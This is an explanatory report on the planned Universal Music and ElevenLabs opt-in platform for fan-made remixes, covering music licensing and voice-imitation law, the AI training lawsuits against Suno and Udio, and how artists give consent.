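# The Universal Music and ElevenLabs service for remaking songs with artists' consent

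## What the service is and what is known about it

Universal Music Group and ElevenLabs are planning a service on which music fans will use AI to make remixes and new versions of existing songs. Fans will be able to rework a song only if its artist has agreed. Universal is the largest music company in the world, and ElevenLabs develops AI models for sound and speech. Yana Lubnina (2026) described the plan in *«Еще недавно это звучало бы безумно»* (roughly, "Not long ago this would have sounded crazy"), a short column that the Russian radio station Kommersant FM carried on 19 November 2026.

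Universal and ElevenLabs had announced the service ten weeks earlier, on 10 September, as the first product of a multi-year licensing agreement. It was then in development and had no name.

The service is what the music business calls opt-in, meaning that an artist's work is left out unless the artist agrees to its use. Those who agree are called participating artists, and anything a user makes from their songs is called a fan-made version.

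### Songs, recordings and the companies that control them

A track on a streaming service contains two separate pieces of property. The composition is the song's melody, harmony and words, and the sound recording is one fixed performance of that composition. Dolly Parton wrote "I Will Always Love You" and released a recording of it in 1974. Whitney Houston's 1992 version is a second recording of the same composition, with different musicians and a different owner.

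Different companies usually manage a song's recording and its composition. A record label pays for recordings, releases and markets them, and usually controls how others may use them. A music publisher licenses compositions on behalf of songwriters, collects the money and pays them their share. The three biggest groups, Universal, Sony and Warner, are known as the majors, and each runs both labels and a publisher.

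The terms for remaking a song depend on the same distinction. Houston's version is a cover, a new recording of somebody else's song, and it uses no sound from Parton's recording. A remix starts from an existing recording. The remixer might keep the vocal and replace everything else, or speed the track up and give it a new beat. A mashup combines parts of two or more recordings, typically the singing from one over the instruments of another.

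AI somewhat blurs the distinction between remixes and covers. Software can take a finished recording and generate entirely new audio that keeps the tune and the words. It works from an existing recording, as a remix does, but the result is close to a cover. The label matters because remixes and covers require different permissions.

### What the companies announced

Universal Music Group (2026) published the joint announcement on its website, and ElevenLabs published its own, nearly identical version. ElevenLabs will launch the platform, while Universal supplies the licence and, in the words of ElevenLabs' chief executive Mati Staniszewski, its "global community and rights management expertise". The companies also intend to jointly develop AI audio products for artists and songwriters, and they promise more products for fans "in the months and years to come", but they gave no details of either.

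The announcement lists four things that fans will be able to make from the songs of participating artists:

- remixes
- mashups
- "new track interpretations"
- "personalized vocal experiences"

Remixes and mashups are familiar terms, but the companies coined the other two phrases and neither has defined them. A "new track interpretation" is presumably something like a cover or a change of genre. Spotify, the streaming service, is preparing a similar tool, for which the Financial Times has given the example of a folk song reworked as a dance track. ElevenLabs may have the same kind of thing in mind, though this is a guess based on Spotify's tool.

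"Personalized vocal experiences" could mean several different features. A fan's voice might replace the lead vocal, a star's voice might sing a line with the fan's name in it, or one participating artist might appear to sing another's song. The Next Web's *ElevenLabs signs its first major-label deal* takes the phrase to mean synthetic singing in a participating artist's voice. It calls this the uncomfortable part of the deal, because Universal spent part of 2023 getting an AI-made imitation of two of its artists removed from streaming services. The article's interpretation is plausible, since ElevenLabs made its name with synthetic voices, but the companies' wording would also cover something much tamer, and they have published nothing that clarifies which they mean.

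Universal and ElevenLabs wrote of "participating artists and songwriters" and of a platform built on "artist participation", but did not use the term opt-in. That term came from the press. ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026) describes the platform as drawing only on the music of artists who opt in, and Tate (2026), in *Universal Music Group is collaborating with ElevenLabs*, wrote of Universal artists "who want to participate". The opt-in description is very likely right, since Universal's chairman and chief executive, Lucian Grainge, had told investors that the company's earlier agreement with Spotify covered songs by artists "who have opted in", according to the transcript of Universal's second-quarter call published by Stock Alarm (2026). The announcement does not specify what participating involves, or whose consent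 is needed when a song has a singer and several writers.

### How it differs from ElevenLabs' existing music products

ElevenLabs already sells two music products, and the companies stressed that the new platform will be separate from both. ElevenMusic is an app that lets users generate and edit original songs and control the vocals, instruments, style and arrangement. The Music API is an interface that gives other companies' software the same kind of capability. Its customers include social media companies and developers of music software.

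ElevenMusic generates new songs, while users of the new platform will start from a song that other people already know, by an artist whose name is a large part of the appeal, so the platform needs a different licence. According to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs’s $11B valuation is more than twice the size of Suno’s*, ElevenLabs launched ElevenMusic in August 2025 with agreements from Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, and the publisher Kobalt, and later added Believe, a distributor of independent artists. None of the three is a major music company.

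In the new deal, Universal licensed a platform for fans, which the companies distinguish from two other products, including the Music API for developers. The announcement therefore doesn't support The Next Web's conclusion that ElevenLabs "can now offer developers something its rivals cannot". The companies may extend the arrangement later, but they have not said that a business using the Music API will get anything from Universal's catalogue.

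### The two companies

Most of Universal's revenue comes from recordings. It took in €3.39 billion between July and September 2026, of which about three quarters (€2.56 billion) came from recorded music, €590 million from publishing and €248 million from merchandise, according to *Universal Music wächst im dritten Quartal zweistellig* (Schwarzkopp, 2026). Its best sellers that quarter included Olivia Rodrigo, Ariana Grande and the Beatles. Universal leads the market in recordings and comes second to Sony in publishing, with Warner's publisher some way behind. It can therefore often license both the recording and the composition of a track, but not always, because an artist on a Universal label may sing songs by writers whom Sony or Warner publishes.

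Staniszewski and Piotr Dąbkowski founded ElevenLabs in 2022. The company has headquarters in London and New York and builds voice and audio models, creative tools and conversational agents that work in more than 70 languages. Investors valued it at $11 billion in February 2026, and in May it reported annual recurring revenue above $500 million, up from $350 million at the end of 2025. Music is a fairly recent addition to its products. In April the company counted a little over 4,000 independent and emerging artists on ElevenMusic, a small number compared with its wider customer base.

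ElevenLabs has a mixed record with other people's voices, which matters for a service that promises vocal experiences. It runs a marketplace where businesses can request permission to use the voices of well-known people who have licensed them, including Michael Caine. But Music Business Worldwide reports that in November 2025 the company settled a suit by two voice actors who alleged that it had cloned their voices without permission. It also reports that a group of journalists and voice workers brought a class action over voiceprints in May 2026, which was still ongoing in September.

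The agreement was ElevenLabs' first with a major record label. Universal had been making deals with AI music companies since October 2025, when it settled its copyright suit against Udio, a start-up whose software generates music from a written description. By the summer of 2026 Grainge was telling investors that "licensed innovation is replacing unlicensed exploitation", and he named Udio, the start-up Klay, Stability AI and the chipmaker Nvidia among Universal's partners.

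### What the companies have not disclosed

The September announcement gives no name, launch date or price for the platform, which is still in development. The announcement also leaves open whether users will subscribe, pay for each version or use the service for free, and in which countries it will be available.

A bigger gap is that Universal and ElevenLabs named no artists who had agreed to take part. Universal's licence makes songs available in principle, but under an opt-in rule the catalogue at launch will include only artists who have agreed by then, which could be thousands of acts or a few dozen. The number matters even more for mashups, because both songs have to be in the catalogue. Universal is also the only announced licensor, so a fan presumably couldn't set a Universal singer over a Sony artist's backing track. ElevenLabs might add the independent music it has licensed for ElevenMusic,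 but the companies have not mentioned doing so.

The companies have promised to pay artists and songwriters but have not disclosed the terms. Staniszewski said that the companies would ensure that they "are fairly compensated", and the announcement refers to their sharing "in the value created", but neither statement specifies a rate. The companies have not explained whether an artist earns something when a fan makes a version, when someone listens to it, or when ElevenLabs uses a recording for training, which means adjusting a model's parameters on many recordings until it can produce music itself. Nor have they said whether they will train models on Universal's recordings at all. "Built on licensed music" could describe a model trained on the catalogue or one that only processes whichever song the user picks.

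The Next Web asked who will own a vocal that a fan generates from a participating artist, how anyone could license it to others, and whether the fan may upload it to a streaming service. The announcement doesn't address these questions. They are probably the most important unknowns for users, since a remix they can post anywhere is a very different product from one that never leaves an app.

### News since September

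Little has come out since. Universal presented its third-quarter results on 29 October, and Grainge spoke to investors about AI afterwards. Schlinger (2026), in *Lucian Grainge lobt Frank Briegmann vor internationalen Investoren*, reports that he spoke mostly about the flood of machine-made tracks on streaming services. Grainge said that about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks were arriving in early 2025 and more than 90,000 now, and complained that on some large platforms up to five of the ten top blues albums came from AI acts without clear labelling. He called for "licensed innovation", transparency and fair economic terms, and did not present the figures as an argument against AI. He also wanted streaming services to stop paying for unethically produced AI tracks on the same basis as for music with real and lasting demand. The ElevenLabs platform fits that programme, but this does not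 establish when it will launch.

On 10 November ElevenLabs' web page about the deal still described the platform as "now in development". This is weak evidence of the platform's status, because companies seldom revise old announcements. Lubnina's column of 19 November, in which she wrote that there were no details yet about the platform, is better evidence.

Lubnina's column also describes Udio's planned subscription service, in which everything users create stays on the platform and consenting artists receive money both for training and for every track fans make. She presents these terms as what the parties have "apparently" agreed. Because she turns to Udio straight after introducing the ElevenLabs deal, readers could easily mistake these for the terms of the ElevenLabs service. ElevenLabs and Universal have so far announced no such terms, though they may end up with something similar,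 including a closed service in which users can play fan-made versions but cannot download them or publish them elsewhere.

Three other services are similar enough to compare, and Universal has agreements with all of them. Spotify's tool will let paying subscribers make AI covers and remixes of songs by artists who have opted in. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026) reports that the Financial Times' sources expect it in the first quarter of 2027, at perhaps $4 to $5 a month on top of the normal subscription. Udio is rebuilding its music generator as a platform trained on licensed music. Music Business Worldwide's *3 things you might have missed from Universal’s Q3 earnings call* gave 2026 as the expected start of this change, but Udio now promises it for 2027, according to Lubnina. Klay is a start-up with a Universal licence for AI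 music.

Of these, Spotify and Udio have disclosed the most, so their arrangements are the closest guide, though an imperfect one, to the details ElevenLabs and Universal have not disclosed. Spotify can add remixes to a streaming service that people already pay for, with playlists, charts and a royalty system in place, whereas ElevenLabs has to build an audience for a new product. Universal may therefore have agreed to different terms with ElevenLabs.

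## Whose permission a new version of a song needs

An AI music service can train a model on a song, let users make a new version of it, or imitate a singer's voice. A new version needs permission from whoever controls the composition, and nearly always from the owner of the recording too. Imitating a recognisable singer needs that singer's permission in some American states, though Congress has not yet passed a national rule. American courts have yet to decide lawsuits over whether training on recordings needs permission.

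### Producing a version

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 106*, only the owner of a copyright may copy the work, prepare derivative works from it, distribute it or perform it in public, or authorise others to do so. A derivative work is based on an earlier work, and the U.S. Code (2024) lists musical arrangements and sound recordings as examples. Nearly any change a fan makes to somebody else's song, such as adding a beat or rewriting a verse, produces a derivative work.

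In its notes, the House committee that worked on the 1976 Copyright Act explained the limits of the right to prepare derivative works. A derivative work infringes only if it takes some portion of the original, so anyone may write a song that shares only a genre or mood with a famous one. Preparing a derivative work can infringe even if nobody records it. The committee also wrote that a transmission to a service's subscribers is a public performance even when they listen in different places and at different times, so even a closed service needs licences.

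Congress gave the owners of recordings weaker protection than it gave the owners of compositions. Under section 114(b) of the U.S. Code's *Scope of exclusive rights in sound recordings*, a label controls copies that "directly or indirectly recapture the actual sounds" of its recording. It also controls works in which those sounds are "rearranged, remixed, or otherwise altered in sequence or quality", which fairly describes a conventional remix. But the label has no rights over a new recording made entirely of other sounds, however closely they imitate the old ones. According to the House committee's notes, reprinted in the U.S. Code (1994), this holds even when one performer tries to copy another as exactly as possible. Taylor Swift relied on this rule when she re-recorded four of her early albums while other people owned the originals.

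How the rule applies when software does the imitating is less clear. Suppose a model takes in a recording and generates new audio with the same tune and phrasing and a similar drum sound, but none of the original waveform. The user could argue that these are "other sounds" and don't need the label's permission. The label could reply that the exemption covers only an "independent fixation", and that audio computed from its recording is not independent of it. Congress chose these words in the 1970s, and they don't settle the matter. The argument may have little practical effect, though, because the software has to copy the recording before it can work on it, and that copy needs the label's permission unless an exception applies.

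For compositions there is one big exception. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 115*, anyone may record and distribute a song that has already come out in the United States, without the writers' consent, by following a set procedure and paying a royalty. This compulsory licence is what lets a band release a cover of a song whose writer dislikes the band. It has three restrictions that matter for AI services:

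- The new arrangement may suit the performer's style, but it must not "change the basic melody or fundamental character of the work".
- The licence doesn't allow anyone to duplicate another person's recording without the owner's authorisation, which rules out remixes and mashups.
- The main purpose must be to distribute recordings to the public for private use. A version that one fan makes and nobody else can hear fits this badly.

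The House committee wanted to let licensees adapt a song to their style without allowing the music to be "perverted, distorted, or travestied", according to CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes*. A folk song reworked as a dance track would probably be allowed because it keeps the tune and words, but a version with a rewritten chorus would not. It is hard to say whether a cheerful song could be slowed to half speed and moved into a minor key.

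A platform that offers open-ended editing can't safely rely on this licence, because it doesn't know in advance whether a user will keep the melody. It needs to negotiate licences with publishers as well as labels. This may be why Universal and ElevenLabs mentioned participating songwriters as well as artists.

### Imitating a singer's voice

Copyright doesn't cover a voice, and under section 114(b) a sound-alike recording doesn't infringe the copyright in the original recording. Singers rely instead on the right of publicity, which comes mostly from state law and gives people control over commercial uses of their identity. In the best-known case about singing, decided in 1988, Bette Midler had refused to appear in a Ford commercial, so the advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. The agency had a licence for the song, but a federal appeals court held that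 deliberately imitating a distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product was unlawful in California.

Tennessee went further with the ELVIS Act, which took effect in July 2024 and was the first state law to address AI imitations of musicians. It protects any sound that people can readily identify with a particular person, famous or not, whether the sound is that person's real voice or a simulation. It also makes a company liable for supplying software whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice without authorisation. A record company with an exclusive contract can sue on its artist's behalf, so a service that offers synthetic vocals has good reason to get the label's agreement as well as the singer's.

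Other states have their own rules, and some protect much less. A Senate bill, the NO FAKES Act, would create a federal right in a person's voice and likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). The bill would require online platforms to remove replicas that the person portrayed had not licensed (Roll Call, 2026, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*).

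The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the bill would add a layer of internet censorship without addressing the real privacy harms of AI replicas (Trendacosta, 2026, *Tell Congress*). A few senators also raised free-speech concerns in committee but believed they could resolve them before a vote of the full Senate, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*. That vote had apparently not taken place by early December 2026, and the bill is not law.

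The version of the bill that senators introduced in 2025 required a written licence with a reasonably specific description of how the licensee would use the replica. If the bill passes with that condition, an opt-in service could not rely on an artist's general agreement to "AI uses".

A singer has much less control over a vocal that she actually recorded. In 2006 the same federal appeals court ruled against Debra Laws, who objected when Sony let Jennifer Lopez sample one of Laws's recordings. The court held that federal copyright law displaced Laws's claim because the claim concerned the use of the recording itself. Unless her contract gives her a veto, a singer may therefore have almost no claim over a remix of her own vocal, even though she may have a strong claim when a new version has her voice singing words she never sang.

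A proposed class action before a Massachusetts court concerns how far identity rights apply to general music generators. Jason Isbell and three other artists filed it in September 2026 against Suno, a start-up whose software turns written descriptions into finished songs. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* reports that they accuse the company of extracting and exploiting musicians' identifying attributes. If they win, developers could need singers' consent even for a product that never offers to imitate anyone by name. ElevenLabs has also faced lawsuits, over speaking voices.

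### Moral rights in Europe

European songwriters keep some control over their songs even after selling the copyrights. The Berne Convention, a copyright treaty that most countries have signed, gives authors a "moral right" to object to changes that would harm their honour or reputation. American copyright law gives such a right to some visual artists but not to songwriters.

In France an author cannot sell or give up the moral right to object to changes to a work, and the right passes to the author's heirs. France's highest civil court applied it to an American work in 1991, when the heirs of the director John Huston objected to a colourised version of *The Asphalt Jungle*. American law allowed the film's owner to add colour, but the court sided with the heirs. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2008 that even turning a song into a ringtone could endanger the composer's moral interests.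 Performers have similar, usually narrower, rights in many European countries. In Britain, authors can waive their moral rights in writing.

Reworkings also need more permissions in Europe, because it has no equivalent of the American compulsory licence for them. In Germany, the collecting society GEMA licenses songs on behalf of writers and publishers. It can license a cover that leaves the song essentially unchanged, but someone who adapts the song has to ask the writer or publisher.

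A publisher's agreement may therefore not be enough for a fan-made version available in Paris or Berlin. A songwriter who generally accepts dance remixes could still object to a version that put racist lyrics to her tune. A service can reduce this risk by asking songwriters directly and restricting what users may do, but it can't remove the risk in countries where authors cannot waive the right to object.

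### The permissions for one song

A new version of one song can require many permissions, as an invented example shows. A producer called Kestrel releases "Night Ferry", with a featured singer, Mara Vale, on lead vocals. Kestrel's label owns the recording. Ines Roth and Dan Okafor wrote the song together and have different publishers. The track also contains a sample, which is sound copied from another record. The sample is two bars of a recognisable horn tune from a 1974 soul single. Another label owns that recording, and a third publisher controls the song on it.

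The table shows how many permissions American law would normally require for each of four versions, leaving aside any opt-in rule. The last version replaces Vale's voice with that of another star, Joel Marsh. All four keep the horn tune.

| Who has to agree | Remix | Cover in a new genre, played by musicians | Cover in a new genre, generated from the recording | Version in Joel Marsh's voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
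| Kestrel's label | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Owner of the 1974 recording | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Roth's publisher | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Okafor's publisher | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Publisher of the sampled song | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Joel Marsh | no | no | no | yes |
| Marsh's label | no | no | no | yes |
| **Total** | **5** | **3** | **5** | **7** |

The remix needs five permissions because it uses both recordings and every composition in them. Kestrel must have cleared the horns before releasing the track, but such clearances often cover only the original release, so the platform can't assume they extend to thousands of fan remixes. Appeals courts disagree about whether a tiny, unrecognisable sample needs a licence, but two bars of a tune listeners know would need one under either view.

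Musicians who play the song from scratch don't need permission from either label, but they still need it from the three publishers, because replaying the horn tune uses the sampled song even though it copies no sound from the 1974 single. In the United States, they could use the compulsory licence instead of seeking the publishers' consent if they kept the melody and character of "Night Ferry".

Using software to generate the cover from Kestrel's recording probably requires permission from both labels again. The finished audio may contain no sound from the recording, but the software copied the recording, including the horns, to make it. But a developer could argue that fair use, an exception discussed below, excuses a temporary copy.

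The version in Marsh's voice also needs Marsh's permission in states that protect voices. It needs his label's permission too, because the developers would copy the label's recordings to build a model of his singing. If Marsh recorded fresh samples for the model, nobody would need to copy his old records, but his label would probably still have a say under his exclusive contract.

Under American law, any co-writer of a song may give non-exclusive permission to use the whole song, as long as they share the income with the other co-writers. Publishers rarely let licensees rely on this rule, and normally license only their own shares. Many other countries require all the co-owners to agree.

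Vale isn't in the table because she presumably signed over the rights in her performance when she recorded it. But if the service has an opt-in rule that requires consent from everyone named on the track, the remix needs seven agreements, from the five companies, Kestrel and Vale.

If Universal owned Kestrel's label and Roth's publisher, it could grant two of the five permissions needed for a remix. The other three would have to come from companies that have not announced any part in the ElevenLabs deal. Songs with one writer and no samples will be far easier to offer, and may well make up most of the catalogue at launch.

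### The dispute over training

Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in Boston and Udio in New York in June 2024, alleging that both start-ups had trained their models on recordings copied without permission. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both start-ups the following month. Universal and Sony are still suing Suno.

Sony had not settled with Udio by June 2026 either, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026). It has since filed a second New York case, over thousands more recordings, after the court refused to let it expand the first. The summary of Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* reports the new case without naming the defendant, which is almost certainly Udio.

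The Boston case has grown in the same way. The original complaint listed 560 recordings, which the labels described as illustrative because Suno would not disclose what it had trained on. They later got access to the training data and tried to add 61,026 works. Judge F. Dennis Saylor refused in August 2026 and suggested a separate suit, which the labels filed on 18 September over 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). American courts can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so the theoretical maximum award rises from $84 million for 560 recordings to about $9 billion for 60,202.

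Suno has admitted taking audio from YouTube with a downloading program called YT-DLP, and its answer to the new suit repeats the admission. According to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026), the company also acknowledges that it built its models by having a program derive statistical information from millions of recordings. Its main defence is fair use.

Fair use is an exception that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for it. Suno has argued since 2024 that it copied recordings only as a behind-the-scenes step in making new songs, and that nobody owns a musical style. Section 114(b) helps this argument. If the law allows a new recording that merely sounds like an old one, the labels have little claim against Suno's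 output unless it reproduces actual sounds from their recordings, so their case rests mostly on the copies Suno made during training.

The labels reply that Suno copied whole recordings for commercial gain to make music that competes with theirs. They rely partly on a theory called market dilution, under which large numbers of machine-made songs can harm the market for human ones even if no song copies another. Their September complaint cites a report by the streaming service Deezer that AI tracks made up more than half of daily uploads in July 2026. That figure measures uploads, not listening, so the labels will still need evidence that listeners or licensees are switching to AI music.

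The labels also allege that Suno broke the law by getting around YouTube's protection against downloading. This claim could succeed even if training is fair use. Suno questions whether the labels are entitled to bring it. Both sides also expect to dispute whether the law covers YouTube's "rolling cipher", which scrambles the addresses of its audio files. Suno also accuses the labels of misusing their copyrights to extend a monopoly over music.

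American judges have ruled on similar questions about books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic made fair use of books when it trained its Claude models on them, but not when it built a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic later settled that case for $1.5 billion. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided in favour of Meta because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of harm. He added that market dilution would often defeat a fair-use defence if plaintiffs could prove it. The labels seem to draw on both opinions, likening YouTube downloads to pirated books and using Deezer's figures as evidence of dilution.

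Universal's deals with AI companies may be of limited help in arguing that developers who train without paying deprive it of income. The deals are evidence that a market for training licences exists, but Judges Alsup and Chhabria both rejected the argument about lost income. The argument is circular, because a copyright owner is entitled to charge for training only if the law requires permission for it.

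In the closest dispute involving songs, Universal and two other publishers, Concord and ABKCO, are suing Anthropic over the lyrics of 499 songs. In March 2026 they asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule that training Claude on the lyrics and Claude's outputs both infringed their copyrights, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic replied that the training was fair use and that users were responsible for any lyrics Claude reproduced, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

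Judge Lee's comments have given both sides some encouragement. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that at one hearing she appeared open to the fair-use defence and said "mash-up" lyrics might qualify. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at another she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the types of output at issue. Her remark about mash-ups concerned text that an AI produces from many lyrics, so it gives little support to a fan who wants to combine two particular recordings.

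By the end of October 2026, no court had decided whether Suno's training was fair use. Suno has asked the judge to pause the second case until he rules in the first, and the motions that could settle the question in the first case are due by 22 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). A decision is therefore unlikely before the second half of 2027, and appeals could follow.

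GEMA sued Suno in Germany in January 2025, saying Suno's software had closely imitated songs including "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5", and won at the Munich Regional Court on 31 July 2026. Higher courts could overturn this first-instance judgment, so *Humans 1, AI 0* (Green, 2026) goes too far in calling it a landmark that stops AI models from legally taking human music.

German law also differs in ways that limit the ruling's relevance to the Boston case. It has no general fair-use defence, only specific exceptions, including one for automated analysis of text and data. The same Munich court had ruled in November 2025 that this exception didn't protect OpenAI, whose models had memorised song lyrics. GEMA represents songwriters and publishers, so its case against Suno concerned compositions. The American rule that allows imitations of recordings therefore wouldn't have helped Suno even if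 it had applied in Germany.

Other owners of compositions are suing too. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026) lists cases by the Danish society Koda, its Canadian counterpart SOCAN, and the publisher Round Hill. Round Hill says its damages could reach $1 billion and that it doesn't intend to settle.

Training on "Night Ferry" would need the same five permissions as a remix, unless the training was fair use, in which case it would need none. But a victory for Suno would not let its users remix the song, because fair use in training doesn't excuse a user's copy of a particular song. ElevenLabs would still need Universal's licence for the fan platform, though it might pay less for any training.

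### Suno's licensed models

Suno changed its approach while the lawsuits continued. On 9 September 2026, the day before Universal and ElevenLabs announced their deal, it released v6, a new family of models it developed with the music companies Warner and BMG and the distributor Believe. It retired its older models the same day, as it had promised in its settlement with Warner (Constantin, 2026, *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*).

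Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said the company had trained v6 "entirely from scratch", and that the data included nothing from Universal or Sony. Music Business Worldwide reports that Suno combined music from its partners with information about users' preferences. The software makes two versions of each song a user requests, and Suno records which one the user prefers. The company says this information doesn't include audio that users upload.

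Campbell (2026) reports in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* that Universal and Sony filed a lawsuit in September arguing that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music. They may have the preference data in mind. If users were choosing between songs made by the older models, their choices could carry over some of what those models had learned from Universal's and Sony's recordings. This is a guess at the labels' reasoning, and whether such indirect learning infringes copyright is a new legal question.

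A Warner recording may contain a song whose writers are with Universal's or Sony's publisher, and Warner can't license those writers' shares of the composition. It's unclear from Brody's assurance whether Suno removed such tracks or excluded only recordings that Universal and Sony own.

The v6 models show that a company can release a competitive music generator without the two largest catalogues. This weakens Universal's bargaining position over training, since a developer that can't agree terms can use other catalogues instead. It doesn't weaken Universal's position over fan-made versions, because someone who wants to remix an Olivia Rodrigo song can't substitute a Warner artist. Retiring the old models also doesn't end the lawsuits, which concern copies that Suno has already made.

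### Whether a fan can own a fan-made version

A fan who types "make this a bossa nova" and accepts the result almost certainly owns no American copyright in it. American copyright law protects only human authorship, as a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in March 2025. Two months earlier, the US Copyright Office had concluded that prompts alone don't give users enough control over the output to make them its authors. People can own what they add themselves, such as lyrics they write or a sufficiently creative arrangement of AI-generated parts.

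A fan-made version is also a derivative work, so the fan can own at most the new material, and the original writers and label keep everything else. If the fan had no permission to use the song, American law does not protect any part of the new version that uses it unlawfully. Even someone who relies on the compulsory licence for covers gets no separate copyright in the arrangement without the express consent of the song's owner.

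A fan who writes and sings a new verse for "Night Ferry" could therefore own the words and the recorded performance of that verse, but couldn't release the full track without the permissions in the table. A fan who cuts and rearranges stems, the separate vocal and instrumental parts of the recording, might have a thin copyright in the arrangement.

Since 1988, British law has treated the person who makes the arrangements necessary to create a computer-generated work as its author. Lawyers disagree about whether this rule works for modern AI, and the government has considered abolishing it.

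The platform's terms could take away even the rights a fan does have. A service might require users to transfer their contributions to the label or license them for free.

The lack of copyright in AI output is also a problem for Universal. If software generates a new vocal with no human author, there may be no copyright in that recording in the United States. Someone who copied it would still need permission for the song, and perhaps from the singer whose voice it imitated, but the label might have no recording copyright to enforce. Universal therefore has a reason to prefer contracts and technical limits that keep fan-made versions inside the service.

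## How artists give, limit and withdraw consent

Most recording contracts give the label control of the recording, so Universal could often license a remix without asking the singer. The service still requires artists to opt in. The label and the publishers first license their catalogues to the service, and then each artist decides whether to take part. Fans can remake a song only after the label, the publishers and the artist have all agreed.

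Universal and ElevenLabs have not published their consent procedure. The closest comparisons are Spotify's tool, Udio's planned app and ElevenLabs' earlier agreements, but the companies behind them have said much more about the first layer than the second.

### Spotify's licences and its search for artists

Spotify had signed four licences for its covers and remixes tool by the end of October 2026.

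| Licensor | Date | What the licence covers | Who decides next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 21 May | recordings and compositions | artists and songwriters |
| Merlin | 4 August | recordings from independent labels | artists on those labels |
| Kobalt | 13 August | compositions | songwriters, by an undisclosed procedure |
| Believe | 20 October | recordings | artists and labels, in two steps |

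Sony and Warner were still negotiating. Music Business Worldwide, citing the Financial Times, reports that artists will decide for themselves even if their label has licensed its catalogue. Gustav Söderström, Spotify's co-chief executive, said in August that the company could launch without all the majors and didn't expect to have every artist.

Spotify and Universal have been meeting artists individually to persuade them to join. An anonymous source told the Financial Times that today's major stars had been harder to sign than some veteran acts. Söderström's sales pitch suggests a reason. He told an investor conference in September that artists from the 1980s and 1990s who want to earn more currently have to hope that another artist will cover or remix their songs, whereas with the tool they can hope that all their fans will. A current star has less need of a revival, and probably has more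 to lose if odd versions of a new single start circulating. The evidence is a single source, but if the pattern holds, the songs available at launch will tend to be older than those in the charts.

Olivia Rodrigo, a Universal artist, told The Hollywood Reporter in October that she "would never use AI in any of my music" and called this a "hard line". She was talking about her own records and didn't mention Spotify's tool or the ElevenLabs platform. A musician could avoid AI in the studio and still let fans use it to remake the finished songs, but it would be surprising if Rodrigo signed up early.

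ElevenLabs will approach many Universal artists after Spotify and Udio have asked for their consent. An artist who turned down Spotify has little reason to accept a new platform with no audience yet, but one who agreed may be easier to persuade again.

### How companies ask

Believe owns TuneCore, a service through which musicians release their own music. Hypebot's *Believe, TuneCore Artists Can Opt Into Spotify’s AI Remix Tool* (2026) describes how both companies will ask for consent in two steps. Artists and labels first say whether they want Believe to consider them for AI programmes. Those who say yes receive information about Spotify's tool and decide separately whether to join it, so the first step alone does not enrol them in any service.

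Kobalt's 2025 agreement with ElevenLabs is the best-documented case, because Billboard obtained the email that Kobalt sent to its songwriters. The licence is worldwide and lasts two years. Writers who opt in let ElevenLabs train a music generator on their songs in return for a share of royalties. In the email, Kobalt listed the expected uses as background music for brands and studios, novelty songs and music for social platforms. Kobalt also promised that the generator's output would contain no lyrics, song titles, artists' names or "identifiable soundalikes".

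Consent on those terms is almost useless for the new platform, because fans will want to recognise the song, so ElevenLabs would have to ask Kobalt's writers again. If the two years began when the companies announced the deal, the existing consent will also run out in August 2027.

The Iconic Marketplace, ElevenLabs' marketplace for more than 25 well-known voices, uses a third method, approval of individual requests. This gives the person whose voice is requested much more control than a general opt-in, but it couldn't work for a fan platform. If fans made 10,000 versions of a singer's songs in a day and her manager spent 30 seconds on each, reviewing them would take about 83 hours. A fan platform has to rely on rules that artists set in advance.

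### Permissions that an artist could grant separately

An artist may like one use of AI and hate another. Making Scene's *There Are Humans Inside the WAV File*, an essay for independent musicians, argues that a rights system that records only "AI: yes" or "AI: no" would be nearly useless. An opt-in form could let artists decide separately on training, remixes, mashups and imitations of their voice, and choose which songs to include.

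Udio's planned app, Starstruck, will have four modes that call for different permissions. Hu's *A scoop on Udio's upcoming app, Starstruck* describes them from a recording of a private webinar that Udio and Kobalt held in April 2026. "Remix" changes the genre of a recording. "Cover" generates another artist's version of a song, so the song's writers and the new singer both have to accept the pairing. "Reimagine" keeps the words but replaces the music, so a lyricist might like it more than the composer would. "Create" puts the user's own lyrics in an artist's voice, within limits on topic, language and style.

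Artists and songwriters will opt in to Starstruck through their labels and publishers. Hu doesn't report whether they can accept one mode and refuse the others. Under Udio's agreement with Universal, artists should be able to control whether users imitate their voices, change the style of their songs or combine those songs with other artists' work.

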